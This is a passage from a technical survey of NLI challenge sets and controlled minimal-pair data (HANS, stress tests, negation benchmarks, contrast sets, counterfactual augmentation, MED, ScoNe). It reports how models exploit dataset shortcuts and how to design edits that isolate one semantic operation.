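| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT averages 55% over the six HANS columns, about what guessing would score. Splitting the score by label shows that it answered "entailment" almost every time. A model that always answered "entailment" would produce the same pattern on HANS, but it could not match BERT's 84% on MultiNLI.

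The scores don't show which heuristic a model uses, since lexical overlap alone predicts failure in all three groups. BERT's results don't fit pure word matching, though it seems to have matched words by default and made exceptions. It recognised 39% of the non-entailed items in which the premise joins two nouns with "and" ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" / "The actor saw the doctor"), but none of those that swap subject and object.

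Crowd workers also found HANS hard. They averaged 76% accuracy, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of 200 workers for failing simple control items, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers were about equally accurate on entailed items (75%) and non-entailed items (77%), so the three heuristics probably don't explain their errors.

These scores describe models from 2019 and earlier. They are not estimates for current language models, which are far larger and have had much more training. HANS has also been public since 2019, so newer models may have been trained on its items or templates, and a high score would be hard to interpret.

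### Replacing a single word

HANS rearranges the words of the premise. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short noun phrase, leaving the rest of the sentence in place. A synonym or a more general term produced an entailment, and an antonym or mutually exclusive term produced a contradiction, as when "holding a saxophone" became "holding an electric guitar". The contradiction labels assume that both sentences describe the same scene, a convention that not all annotators share.

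Three crowd workers checked each of the 8,193 items. Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain the errors. All the models in the table were trained on SNLI except a simple program that looked up the two words in WordNet, a database of relations between words.

| System | SNLI test | Substitution set |
|---|---|---|
| DA | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
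| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| KIM (ESIM with WordNet relations added) | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| WordNet lookup | not tested | 85.8% |

Glockner and colleagues conclude from KIM's score that a system needs only word knowledge to do well on these items. The overall scores are weak evidence for this, because 87% of the items are contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would score higher than every system in the table.

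The breakdown by category is better evidence. ESIM labelled 99.7% of the synonym items correctly, but only 25% of those that swap countries and 3% of those that swap planets. A model that matches words would produce this pattern, because the two sentences in each pair share nearly all their words and the model would label them entailment by default. Yet ESIM scored 96% on colours, which are common in SNLI's photo captions.

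Glockner and colleagues then sorted the contradictions by how often the same two words had occurred in training contradictions, one in the premise and the other in the hypothesis. ESIM's accuracy was 40% for pairs that had never occurred this way, 71% for those with one to four occurrences, and over 91% for those with five or more. ESIM had apparently learned much of its word knowledge pair by pair, much like the memorising model that Geiger and colleagues warn about. But a model that only memorised pairs and otherwise answered "entailment" would score zero on the unseen pairs, so some of what ESIM learned carried over to new ones.

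### Stress tests and negation

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) classified the mistakes a leading model had made on MultiNLI and attributed 29% to word overlap and 13% to negation words. They then wrote programs to generate many items of each problematic type. One program replaces a word with its antonym, which turns "I love the Cinderella story" into "I hate the Cinderella story." Five of the six models they tested scored below 20% on these items, mostly because they answered "entailment".

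Other tests add a statement that is always true, which can't change the label because $H \wedge \text{true}$ is equivalent to $H$. Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development set to test whether models treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. The six models' average accuracy on the matched genres fell from 70.5% to 47.2%.

Naik and colleagues infer that the additions lowered the average mainly by reducing the overlap between premise and hypothesis. A negation shortcut would have made the models answer "contradiction" more often, but they answered "neutral" more often instead. Adding "and true is true", which contains no negation, also lowered the average to 53.3%, a fall of 17 points compared with 23 for the original edit. Without this second test, the results would have seemed to confirm a negation shortcut, because the original edit both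 added a negation and reduced the overlap.

Models may also have had few chances to learn negation from their training data. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) used software to find sentences that contain a negation. These made up between 9% (Wikipedia) and 30% (written conversations) of sentences in general English, but only 1.2% in SNLI and 7.2% in RTE. Hossain and colleagues describe negation as underrepresented in NLI benchmarks, but MultiNLI is an exception, with 22.6%, the same as in their sample of book reviews.

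Their second finding does apply to MultiNLI. They took 100 items with negation from each dataset and asked whether removing the negation would change the label. The label would stay the same for 76% of the negations in RTE, 52% in MultiNLI and 48% in SNLI. For example, one SNLI premise describes a man "with no shirt on" performing with a baton, which entails that he is doing something with a baton whether or not the shirt is mentioned. According to *ScoNe* (2023), which introduced another negation benchmark, a later study found the same two problems in a range of other language-understanding datasets.

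To make negation matter, Hossain and colleagues took 500 items from each dataset and negated the main verb of the premise, of the hypothesis, and of both. This gave 4,500 new items, which they labelled by hand. One original item from SNLI produced these four versions:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two people are working on computers. | Two people are near the computers. | entailment |
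| Two people are not working on computers. | Two people are near the computers. | neutral |
| Two people are working on computers. | Two people are not near computers. | contradiction |
| Two people are not working on computers. | Two people are not near computers. | neutral |

The labels follow the rules of natural logic, assuming that working on a computer implies being near it. A model that ignores "not" predicts "entailment" every time, and one that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction gets only the first and third versions right. Hossain and colleagues found that transformers trained on the original datasets struggled with the new items. For MultiNLI, the models still struggled after fine-tuning on the new kind of item.

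*Language models are not naysayers* (2023) tested prompted language models on several negation-focused NLI sets, including the one from Hossain and colleagues. Accuracy was low on most of them, and larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. These results predate current models.

### Missing data or missing ability

A model may fail a challenge set because its training data never showed that the shortcut was wrong, or because it can't compute the distinction at all. The two are easy to confuse because both produce the same wrong answers. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell them apart:

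1. Train a model on the original dataset and measure its accuracy on the original test set and on the challenge set.
2. Continue training on a small number of challenge items, which the challenge test set must not contain.
3. Measure both accuracies again.

If the model now does well on both sets, the original data probably lacked the relevant examples. If neither accuracy changes, the problem may be in the model itself. If accuracy on the original test set falls, the two datasets conflict in some way, for example because they contain different artefacts.

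The stress tests produced all three outcomes. After training on 100 examples from the test that adds "and false is not true", ESIM recovered over 90% of the lost accuracy and still did well on MultiNLI. Training on misspelled words barely helped ESIM or DA. On arithmetic items, such as "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" and "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement", ESIM closed the whole accuracy gap after 100 examples, but its accuracy on MultiNLI dropped.

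A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples, and Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that three simple rules were enough to score above 80% on Naik and colleagues' numerical reasoning test. They report that 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than" and that 95% of these items are neutral. They probably mean the premises, because Naik and colleagues made neutral items by swapping the premise and hypothesis of entailed pairs. In either case, these phrases predict the neutral label, and ESIM could score well by learning that artefact.

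A recovery therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned the intended rule. Naik and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network on items with "and false is not true" added. It scored 69% on a test with the same addition, but only 49% when the addition was "green is not red".

McCoy and colleagues found something similar when they added 30,000 HANS-like items to MultiNLI's training data. BERT then scored 100% in all six parts of HANS. To test whether it had only learned the templates, they repeated the training with some templates left out. BERT still did well on some of the omitted templates. Its accuracy rose from 1% to 93% on items such as "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" / "The senator saw the actor".

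The extra training had a different effect on passives. When the only passives in it were non-entailed, BERT scored 0% on entailed ones, all of which it had labelled correctly before. When the only passives in it were entailed, BERT scored 0% on non-entailed ones. BERT had apparently replaced word matching with another shortcut, treating a passive premise as a sign of whichever label had accompanied it in training.

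DA represents each sentence as an unordered collection of words, so it can't distinguish "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors." In the same experiment, it still scored only 26% on non-entailed overlap items after the extra training. DA's limitation follows from its design, but other models that fail to improve might only need more examples or a different training procedure. Inoculation alone therefore doesn't show that a model has a "fundamental weakness", as Liu, Schwartz and Smith call it.

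Inoculation also requires reasonably balanced labels. On the substitution set from Glockner and colleagues, a model could improve just by learning to answer "contradiction". The method is useful where the labels are balanced. BERT trained on SNLI and MultiNLI fails on the negated items of MoNLI, but *ScoNe* notes that further fine-tuning on such items fixes this. However, when *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) used 100 to 300 altered examples to inoculate a RoBERTa model that draws inferences from tables, the model improved on altered items but got worse on the original tests.

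### Remembered facts and word frequency

A prompted language model can acquire shortcuts from ordinary text, without an NLI training set. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) investigates two of these shortcuts in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. The *attestation bias* is a tendency to answer "entailment" when the training text supports the hypothesis, whatever the premise. The *relative frequency bias* is a tendency to give the same answer when the hypothesis uses a more common expression than the premise.

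McKenna and colleagues' main dataset, Levy/Holt, pairs short sentences that link the same two things in different ways. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas." They replaced the relation in each premise with a random one of the same type, producing premises such as "George Bush resided in Texas", and kept the hypothesis. The new premise should almost never entail the hypothesis, so "entailment" is nearly always the wrong answer.

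The models' training text couldn't be searched, so each model was asked separately whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailment" for 41% of the hypotheses that this measure counted as attested, and for 19% of the others. The ratio of the two rates was 2.2 for GPT-3.5, 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true hardly changed the gap.

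The researchers inspected the random premises and found that 9.6% did entail the hypothesis, so some of these answers were not errors. If such cases are spread evenly over attested and unattested hypotheses, they can't explain the 22-point gap. A more serious limit is that the true-or-false question measures what a model treats as fact, which doesn't show that the model memorised a particular sentence, although McKenna and colleagues suggest it did.

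Changing the names gives further evidence that models rely partly on remembered facts. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and replacing India with Helsinki and rice with apples in both sentences doesn't change the label. GPT-3.5 recognised 92% of the entailments in the original items, but only 67% with rare names and 55% with common ones. LLaMA and PaLM also did worst with common names, though LLaMA lost only 5 points with rare ones.

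To isolate the effect of frequency, McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X", so that the models had few facts to recall, and again used random premises. They estimated how common each expression was from Google's counts of phrases in books. When the hypothesis contained the more common expression, LLaMA was 1.6 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment", GPT-3.5 was 1.8 times as likely, and PaLM was 2.0 times as likely.

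The next table shows how much these biases affect performance on the original Levy/Holt items. It compares items where each bias predicts the gold label with items where it predicts the wrong label. The score summarises precision and recall, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect classifier.

| Model | Attestation predicts the right label | Attestation predicts the wrong label | Frequency predicts the right label | Frequency predicts the wrong label |
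|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |

Attestation matters much more than frequency here, but its effect depends on the data. On RTE-1, a set of longer and more varied sentences, PaLM's score fell only from 87.1 to 83.4 when attestation predicted the wrong label, so PaLM could draw many inferences without help from remembered facts. GPT-4, which McKenna and colleagues tested more briefly, also did substantially worse when either bias predicted the wrong label.

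Word frequency often predicts entailment, so models can use it as a shortcut. General terms tend to be more common than specific ones, and in an upward monotone context, entailment runs from the specific term to the general one. For example, "run" is more common than "sprint", and "She sprinted" entails "She ran." In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) confirmed that the hypotheses of entailed items in NLI datasets tend to contain more frequent predicates than their premises. Language models did poorly on items that break this pattern, and models fine-tuned on NLI data relied on it even more than standard models.

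Fine-tuning can both raise a model's accuracy and strengthen a shortcut. This matters for controlled pairs that replace a noun with a more general one, because the two nouns usually differ in frequency as well as meaning.

### What right and wrong answers can settle

A challenge set can refute the claim that a model follows a particular rule, including a shortcut. ESIM's score of 3% on planets shows that it does not reliably work out which words exclude each other. BERT scored only 39% on premises with "and", but a strict word matcher would have scored zero, so BERT was not strictly matching words.

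Correct answers settle less, because they fit every rule that gives those answers. Suppose a model recognises that "She saw a crow" entails "She saw a bird", and that "She did not see a bird" entails "She did not see a crow". It also gets the reversed pairs right. At least three rules would produce these answers:

- work out that crows are birds, and reverse the relation after "not"
- recall from training that "crow" goes with "bird", and reverse the relation after "not"
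- assume that the more common noun is the more general one, and reverse the relation after "not"

Noun pairs that never occurred together in training would expose the second rule. "Dog" and "mammal" would expose the third, since "dog" is more specific but surely more common. A sentence with two reversals, such as "Nobody can enter without pants", would test whether the model reverses the relation for each operator or only once. A model that passed all these tests could still be following a fourth rule that nobody has thought to test. But the three rules require different intermediate results, such as a noun's frequency or its place in a hierarchy, and researchers can look for those in the model's internal states.

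## Building data that change one thing at a time

A noun's frequency and its place in a hierarchy usually change together, as when "crow" becomes "bird". To find out which of the two affects a model's internal states, a researcher needs pairs of inputs in which only one changes.

### What subtracting two states assumes

A model with fixed weights computes the same internal states whenever it processes the same text. If two items differ only by an edit, any difference between the resulting states is due to that edit. Researchers want to draw a stronger conclusion, namely that the difference is due to the semantic operation behind the edit, such as negation. This requires an assumption, which Aljaafari and colleagues write as

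$$\Delta_o(x_i) = \delta_o + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}_i[\varepsilon_i] \approx 0$$

Here $\Delta_o(x_i)$ is the activation difference that operation $o$ produces on item $x_i$, $\delta_o$ is the effect the operation has on every item, and the instance noise $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever is peculiar to one item, such as its topic or verb. If the noise averages to zero, the mean over many items approaches $\delta_o$. With 300 pairs per operation, as in their dataset, averaging shrinks independent noise to about a seventeenth of its size in a single pair.

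The condition on the noise is weaker than it looks, because if we define $\delta_o$ as the average difference, the remainders average to zero whatever the edits have in common. We must instead defend the claim that edits of one kind share only the intended operation. If they also share a side effect $s_o$, the mean approaches $\delta_o + s_o$, and collecting more pairs does not remove $s_o$.

A change in length is one such side effect. Changing "hired" to "did not hire" adds two words. In the data from Aljaafari and colleagues, negation lengthens the median hypothesis from 6 tokens to 8, while replacing a word with its antonym leaves it at 5. Because the medians over all operations are close (8 before and 9 after), they report that the edits do not systematically alter sentence length. That holds for some operations, such as antonym replacement, but not for negation.

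Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge that an antonym can also differ from the original word in frequency or register. A change in the label may be the most serious side effect. If every negated hypothesis contradicts its premise, anything in the internal state that reflects the answer "contradiction" will appear in every difference.

Suppose that one number in the internal state rises by 3 when a sentence is negated, by 1 for each added word, and by 4 when the answer changes from entailment to contradiction. Changing "hired" to "did not hire" then raises it by 9 on average, however many pairs the researcher has. A control edit, "did indeed hire", adds two words but no negation, and raises the number by 2. Subtracting the control leaves 7, which still combines the effects of negation and the changed answer. The subtraction also assumes that the effects are additive, which is at best approximately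 true of a neural network.

### Confounded and crossed designs

A design is *confounded* if each operation always produces the same label, and *crossed* if each operation occurs with several labels. The examples below all start from the hypothesis "The company hired engineers", and all the sentences concern the same company in the same month. A confounded design might contain only the first and fourth rows.

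| Premise | Edited hypothesis | Label before edit | Label after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company hired three engineers. | The company did not hire engineers. | entailment | contradiction |
| The company hired nobody. | The company did not hire engineers. | contradiction | entailment |
| The company opened an office. | The company did not hire engineers. | neutral | neutral |
| The company hired three engineers. | The company hired software engineers. | entailment | neutral |
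| The company hired three software engineers. | The company hired software engineers. | entailment | entailment |
| The company hired only civil engineers. | The company hired software engineers. | entailment | contradiction |

With only the first and fourth rows, a difference between the traces of negation and of a more specific noun could just be the difference between "contradiction" and "neutral". The dataset from Aljaafari and colleagues has this problem because three of its operations always turn entailment into contradiction and the other three always turn it into neutral. They acknowledge the confound and leave full crossing to future work. They also find that a few directions associated with the label account for 87.8% of the variance in the activation differences. That figure is hard to interpret because anything shared by the operations with the same label counts as part of the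 label.

The crossed rows let us separate the effect of negation from the effect of the label. Let $\lambda$ be the effect of moving from entailment to contradiction, and suppose the opposite move has the effect $-\lambda$. The first row then gives $\delta_{\text{neg}} + \lambda$ and the second gives $\delta_{\text{neg}} - \lambda$. Their average is the effect of negation, and half their difference is the effect of the label. The third row tests whether the effects simply add. If they do, it should give $\delta_{\text{neg}}$ alone, because its label stays neutral.

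| Question | Confounded design | Crossed design |
|---|---|---|
| Does this kind of edit change the internal state? | yes | yes |
| Do two operations with the same label leave different traces? | yes | yes |
| Does negation leave the same trace whatever the label? | no | yes |
| How much of the trace is due to the label? | no | yes, if the effects add |

"No" means that the design cannot answer the question.

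Logic rules out some combinations of edits and labels. Negating an entailed hypothesis always produces a contradiction, so the researcher has to change the premise to get another label. Replacing a noun in the hypothesis $H$ with a more general one, in an upward monotone context, cannot turn entailment into neutral either, because the new hypothesis $H'$ satisfies $W(P) \subseteq W(H) \subseteq W(H')$.

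Aljaafari and colleagues define their abstraction operation as replacing a specific term with a more general one and changing the label from entailment to neutral. In their example, the premise is that the company hired three new engineers, and the hypothesis changes from "The company hired new engineers" to "The company hired new staff". The edited hypothesis still follows from the premise, so "neutral" looks like the wrong label. The label would change as intended in a downward monotone context such as negation, where "The company did not hire engineers" leaves open whether "The company did not hire staff" is true.

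Other combinations are logically possible but awkward to write. To make a negated hypothesis follow, a researcher needs premises about things that did not happen, which photo captions rarely describe. Two negations in one sentence are even harder to phrase naturally.

### Five ways of writing the pairs

| Method | Main advantage | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Templates with slots for words | exact control over wording | few sentence patterns, which a model can learn |
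| Substitution from a lexicon | a known relation between the two words | wrong word senses, bad grammar, recurring word pairs |
| Edits by experts | edits aimed at a chosen phenomenon | small datasets, slow work |
| Edits by crowd workers | more varied sentences | favourite strategies, several changes at once |
| Generation by a language model | cheap and fluent text | doubtful labels, uniform phrasing |

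HANS shows both the advantage and the weakness of templates, since BERT learned some of its patterns without learning a general rule. Recurring word pairs are easier to guard against than recurring templates. Geiger and colleagues split the negated part of MoNLI so that no word is substituted in both the training and test sets.

Labels are the main weakness of generated pairs. Aljaafari and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a definition of each operation, sample substitutions, rules for the label and a six-point checklist, and told it to replace any pair that failed. In pilot runs, the model had often produced pairs whose label a competent reader might hesitate over. The team dropped substitutions of a part for a whole because their labels were inconsistent. A program then checked every record for missing fields, but it could not catch wrong labels. The "staff" example fails the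 checklist's condition that the edited hypothesis must no longer follow from the premise.

*CORE* (2022), which generates label-changing edits for MultiNLI and film reviews automatically, also describes its output as noisier than data made under human supervision.

### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that the creators of a dataset edit its test items themselves. The edited versions of one item form a *contrast set*. Each edit should be small enough to keep any surface clues in the original, but should usually change the gold label. The editors work without consulting a model, so that the edits don't target that model's particular mistakes.

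They made contrast sets for ten datasets. None is a standard NLI dataset, but two have similar tasks. In NLVR2, a model decides whether a sentence is true of a pair of photos. A true sentence about two chow dogs becomes false if "chow dogs" is changed to "cats" or "two" to "three". In PERSPECTRUM, a model decides whether an argument supports or opposes a claim. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand would take roughly 17 to 50 hours.

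The models did worse on the edited items. *Consistency* in the table is the share of sets in which a model answered every item correctly, including the original.

| Dataset | Edits per set | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 1.0 | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM | 1.0 | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 4.8 | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
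| NLVR2 | 2.1 | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

When the researchers answered items that their colleagues had edited, their accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on IMDb and 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, so the edits weren't simply harder.

Consistency should be compared with a baseline, because a model has more chances to make a mistake in a larger set. If its errors were independent, the IMDb model would get both members of a pair right $0.938 \times 0.842 \approx 79\%$ of the time, so its observed consistency of 78% adds little to the two accuracies. The same calculation gives about 17% for BoolQ, far below the observed 59%. The BoolQ model's errors are therefore concentrated in some of the sets, which we couldn't tell from the accuracies alone.

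Gardner and colleagues describe contrast sets as having only negative predictive power. Like other challenge sets, contrast sets can expose a model's errors but can't confirm that it has none.

Gardner and colleagues also advise editors to record which phenomenon each edit targets. Interpretability researchers need this record because averaging activation differences across different kinds of edits would mix their effects.

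### Counterfactually augmented data

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers make label-changing edits to 2,500 SNLI items. Workers rewrote each hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels, and kept the premise. In a separate task, they rewrote the premise twice and kept the hypothesis. Three other workers judged each new pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. *PairCFR* (2024) gives the final size as 2,266 original items and 9,064 edited ones.

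The instructions forbade unnecessary changes but did not specify what kind of edit to make. For a premise about an older man with glasses, one edit changed "The man has no glasses" to "The man wears glasses", and another changed it to "The man wears bifocals". Elsewhere, "Students are indoors" became "Students are on the soccer field". All three edits are short, but a researcher who wanted to measure the effect of removing a negation could use only the first.

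Together with the originals, the edited premises pair the same hypothesis with all three labels, which is one property of a crossed design. Kaushik and colleagues tested the effect with classifiers that received only the hypothesis. The most common label makes up about 35% of each test set.

| Training data | Original items | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
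| SNLI, 500,000 items | 69.0% | 15.4% | 53.2% | 34.3% |
| Originals and edits, 8,300 items | 44.0% | 25.8% | 43.2% | 34.5% |
| Edits only, 6,600 items | 32.4% | 35.1% | 33.4% | 34.2% |

The first row shows that artefacts remain, even though the scores in the last column look like guessing. A classifier trained on ordinary SNLI scores 53% on the edited hypotheses, so the workers who rewrote them reused some of the usual clues. It scores only 15% on the edited premises, because each hypothesis keeps its old clue while the label changes. These two effects cancel out in the average.

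Kaushik and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on complete items. Training on a combined 8,300 originals and edits, rather than 8,300 ordinary SNLI items, raised its accuracy on edited premises from 44.6% to 64.6% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI items from 77.8% to 73.5%. On edited hypotheses, training on originals and edits gave 69.6%, compared with 74.3% for training on all of SNLI. The large gain on edited premises is good evidence that BERT relied less on the hypothesis alone. But the test and training edits came from the same collection procedure, so these scores don't show whether the improvement carries over to other data.

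### Whether training on edits generalises

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether such edits help RoBERTa generalize to MultiNLI. They trained it on 1,700 original SNLI items, on those items plus their edited versions (8,300 in total), or on 8,300 ordinary SNLI items. Adding the edits to the originals helped, but the model did no better than when trained on the 8,300 ordinary items.

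One explanation is that edited items repeat much of each other's wording. The augmented set contains 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

On the stress test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, training on the augmented set gave worse results than training on even the 1,700 originals alone. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Naik and colleagues' results with the same addition make this explanation uncertain, because the extra words also reduce the overlap between premise and hypothesis.

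In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) offer a theory of why the benefit is limited. They analyse a linear model whose inputs have *robust* features, which predict the label everywhere, and *spurious* features, whose link to the label may change. An ideal edit flips the label by changing every robust feature and no spurious ones. Each spurious feature then has the same average value under both labels, so its covariance with the label is zero and the trained model gives it no weight.

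However, a model trained on edited pairs also learns to ignore any robust feature that the editors leave alone. For example, if they change "The two children are eating" to "The two children are drinking" but never change the number, the model learns to use the verb and ignore "two". It then fails when a test item changes "two" to "three".

Joshi and He prove that incomplete edits can be worse than none. Let $\mu_r$ be the average of the robust features for one label and $\mu_{r1}$ the part of it that belongs to the edited features. If every feature has unit variance and the averages of the robust and of the spurious features both have length 1, then training with edits gives a larger error than training without them whenever

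$$\lVert \mu_{r1} \rVert^2 < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.77$$

Under these assumptions, the edits help only once they cover about three quarters of the robust signal. This threshold is specific to the simple model and wouldn't carry over to a transformer, but the predicted failure can be tested.

To test this, they sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained a separate RoBERTa model for each type, using 700 original items and 700 edits of that type. The baseline model was trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI items.

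| Training data | Tested on word replacements | Tested on insertions | Tested on number changes | Tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on word replacements or insertions improved accuracy on the same type of edit and reduced it on the other types in the table. Phrase replacement, a much broader category, transferred better. When Joshi and He included more types of edit without changing the number of items, accuracy on MultiNLI rose. The original collection's training data was uneven, with 2,760 phrase replacements and only 200 changes to a negation.

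Results were better on sentiment analysis. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews after training on original and edited film reviews, and 80.0% after training on the same number of unedited ones. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make larger and more varied edits to film reviews, and report that these were sometimes better training data than the human edits. But an edit that rewrites much of a review can't isolate a single operation.

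Data that work well for measuring a model can therefore be unsuitable for training it. If researchers fine-tune a model on one kind of edit before examining its internals, the fine-tuning may have caused it to ignore the features that those edits never change.

### Why no single word should predict the label

Joshi and He take it as given which features are spurious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a general criterion. They call a task a *competency problem* if no single feature, such as the presence of one word, gives any information about the label. With three labels, this means that for every feature $x_i$

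$$p(y \mid x_i) = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

They argue that understanding a sentence means combining its words, and that each word can occur in contexts that support any label. Even "amazing" can occur in a negative film review, for example after "not" or in a sarcastic remark. Most real reviews containing "amazing" are positive, but a model that relies on this has learned how people write reviews rather than how to work out what a given review means.

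They model biased writing as selective rejection. In a task with two labels, a writer thinks of examples containing some word, half of them with each label, and rejects a share $r$ of those with the less expected label. Among the remaining examples, the expected label has probability

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

With $r = 0.2$, this probability is 56%. Collecting more data from the same writers doesn't change it and only makes the bias easier to detect.

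One test for whether a word is biased towards a label measures how many standard errors the share of the word's occurrences with that label lies from one third. With a correction for the 28,000 words in SNLI, the threshold is about five standard errors. A word that occurs 100 times counts as an artefact if at least roughly 57% of its occurrences have the same label, but for a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough. The test therefore finds common words that pointwise mutual information ranks low. The strongest artefacts for "neutral" are "for" and "to".

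Researchers gave single-word inputs to a version of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, trained on SNLI. The 50 words with the strongest statistical link to the entailment label raised the model's probability for that label by 14.7 points compared with the 50 words with the weakest link. Single-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect may differ in size in complete sentences.

The claim that all simple correlations are spurious is too strong for some tasks. *Competency Problems* mentions one exception. When a program decides which word a phrase belongs to, grammar almost determines the answer for the combination of "have" and "of". The claim suits NLI better, because a researcher can usually find premises that entail, contradict or leave open the same hypothesis.

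If every minimal edit changes the label, the words that editors leave alone become balanced across the original and edited items combined. But the words they insert, such as "not", can become new artefacts.

*Competency Problems* proves that, in a two-label task that starts from biased data, edited items are free of single-word artefacts only if edits change the label half the time or every edit changes every feature. The second option is impossible in practice. The proof assumes that features, edits and label changes are all independent of each other, which is never true of real sentences, so the paper treats the result as a guideline.

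Real edits follow the guideline only loosely. In the contrast sets for BoolQ, the median word had a label-change rate of 43%, and almost no words in the edited questions remained significant artefacts. For IMDb, the median rate was 100%, and the edited reviews had about as many artefacts as the originals.

Controlled NLI data therefore need edits that leave the label unchanged as well as edits that change it. In the edited hypotheses of the six company items above, "not" and "software" each occur once with every label. But in the premises, "nobody" always occurs with entailment and "only" always occurs with contradiction, so crossing the operations with the labels has created new clues. To remove these clues, the researcher would have to add items such as "The company hired only software engineers", which entails that the company hired software engineers.

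### Monotonicity and nested negation

Monotonicity offers a natural way to vary the label while keeping the operation the same. The same noun replacement leads to different labels in upward and downward monotone contexts, so a model can't get both right by associating the replacement with one label.

Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues built the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED) to test this (*Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, 2019). MED has 1,820 upward items, 3,270 downward items and 292 with no monotonicity information, according to *NeuralLog* (2021), which used it to test a system that combines logic with a neural network. The items cover conditionals, "and" and "or", and words such as "any" that occur mainly in negative contexts.

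Yanaka and colleagues found that leading NLI models scored below 55% and did especially poorly on downward items. The overall score depends heavily on the mix of items. A model that treated every context as upward would get all the upward items right and the downward ones wrong, for a total between 34% and 39%. If the numbers of upward and downward items were swapped, the same model would score at least 61%. Accuracy in each direction is therefore more informative than the total. These scores are from 2019 models and are weak evidence about current ones.

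MED tests whether a model reverses an inference in a downward context. ScoNe-NLI, the inference benchmark from *ScoNe*, also tests whether the model can identify which words a negation applies to. Its items contain up to two negations, and none, one or both of them affect the label. In the following invented examples, each hypothesis repeats its premise with "dog" in place of "poodle".

| Premise | Label | Ignore "not" | Reverse once if there is any "not" | Reverse for every "not" |
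|---|---|---|---|---|
| The girl saw a poodle. | entailment | right | right | right |
| The girl did not see a poodle. | neutral | wrong | right | right |
| The girl, who was not tired, saw a poodle. | entailment | right | wrong | wrong |
| The girl, who was not tired and not hungry, saw a poodle. | entailment | right | wrong | right |
| The girl, who was not tired, did not see a poodle. | neutral | wrong | right | wrong |
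| It is not true that the girl did not see a poodle. | entailment | right | wrong | right |

Each crude rule gets at least half the items right, but none gets them all. To get every item right, a model has to determine whether each "not" applies to seeing the poodle.

*ScoNe* reports that NLI models fine-tuned on other datasets, including data designed for negation, did badly on its examples but succeeded after modest training on ScoNe itself. InstructGPT, an early family of OpenAI models trained to follow instructions, failed "dramatically" when prompted with the NLI items but succeeded on ScoNe-NLG, which tests negation in short narratives. The way the task was posed made a large difference, so the failure on the NLI items doesn't show that these models couldn't reason about negation.

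ScoNe's results are limited to one kind of negation because nearly all its items use "not". The *ScoNe* paper predicts quite different results in languages that express negation with a verb ending.

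## Probes, swaps and feature removal in fine-tuned encoders

One word relation and one context determine the gold label of a well-made controlled pair, so a researcher can write down the steps that lead to the label and look for each of them in a model's internal states. Geiger and colleagues did this with their dataset MoNLI and a fine-tuned BERT. Later studies of similar encoders varied the context and the word pair separately, or removed a feature from the internal state.

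### MoNLI and the effect of "not"

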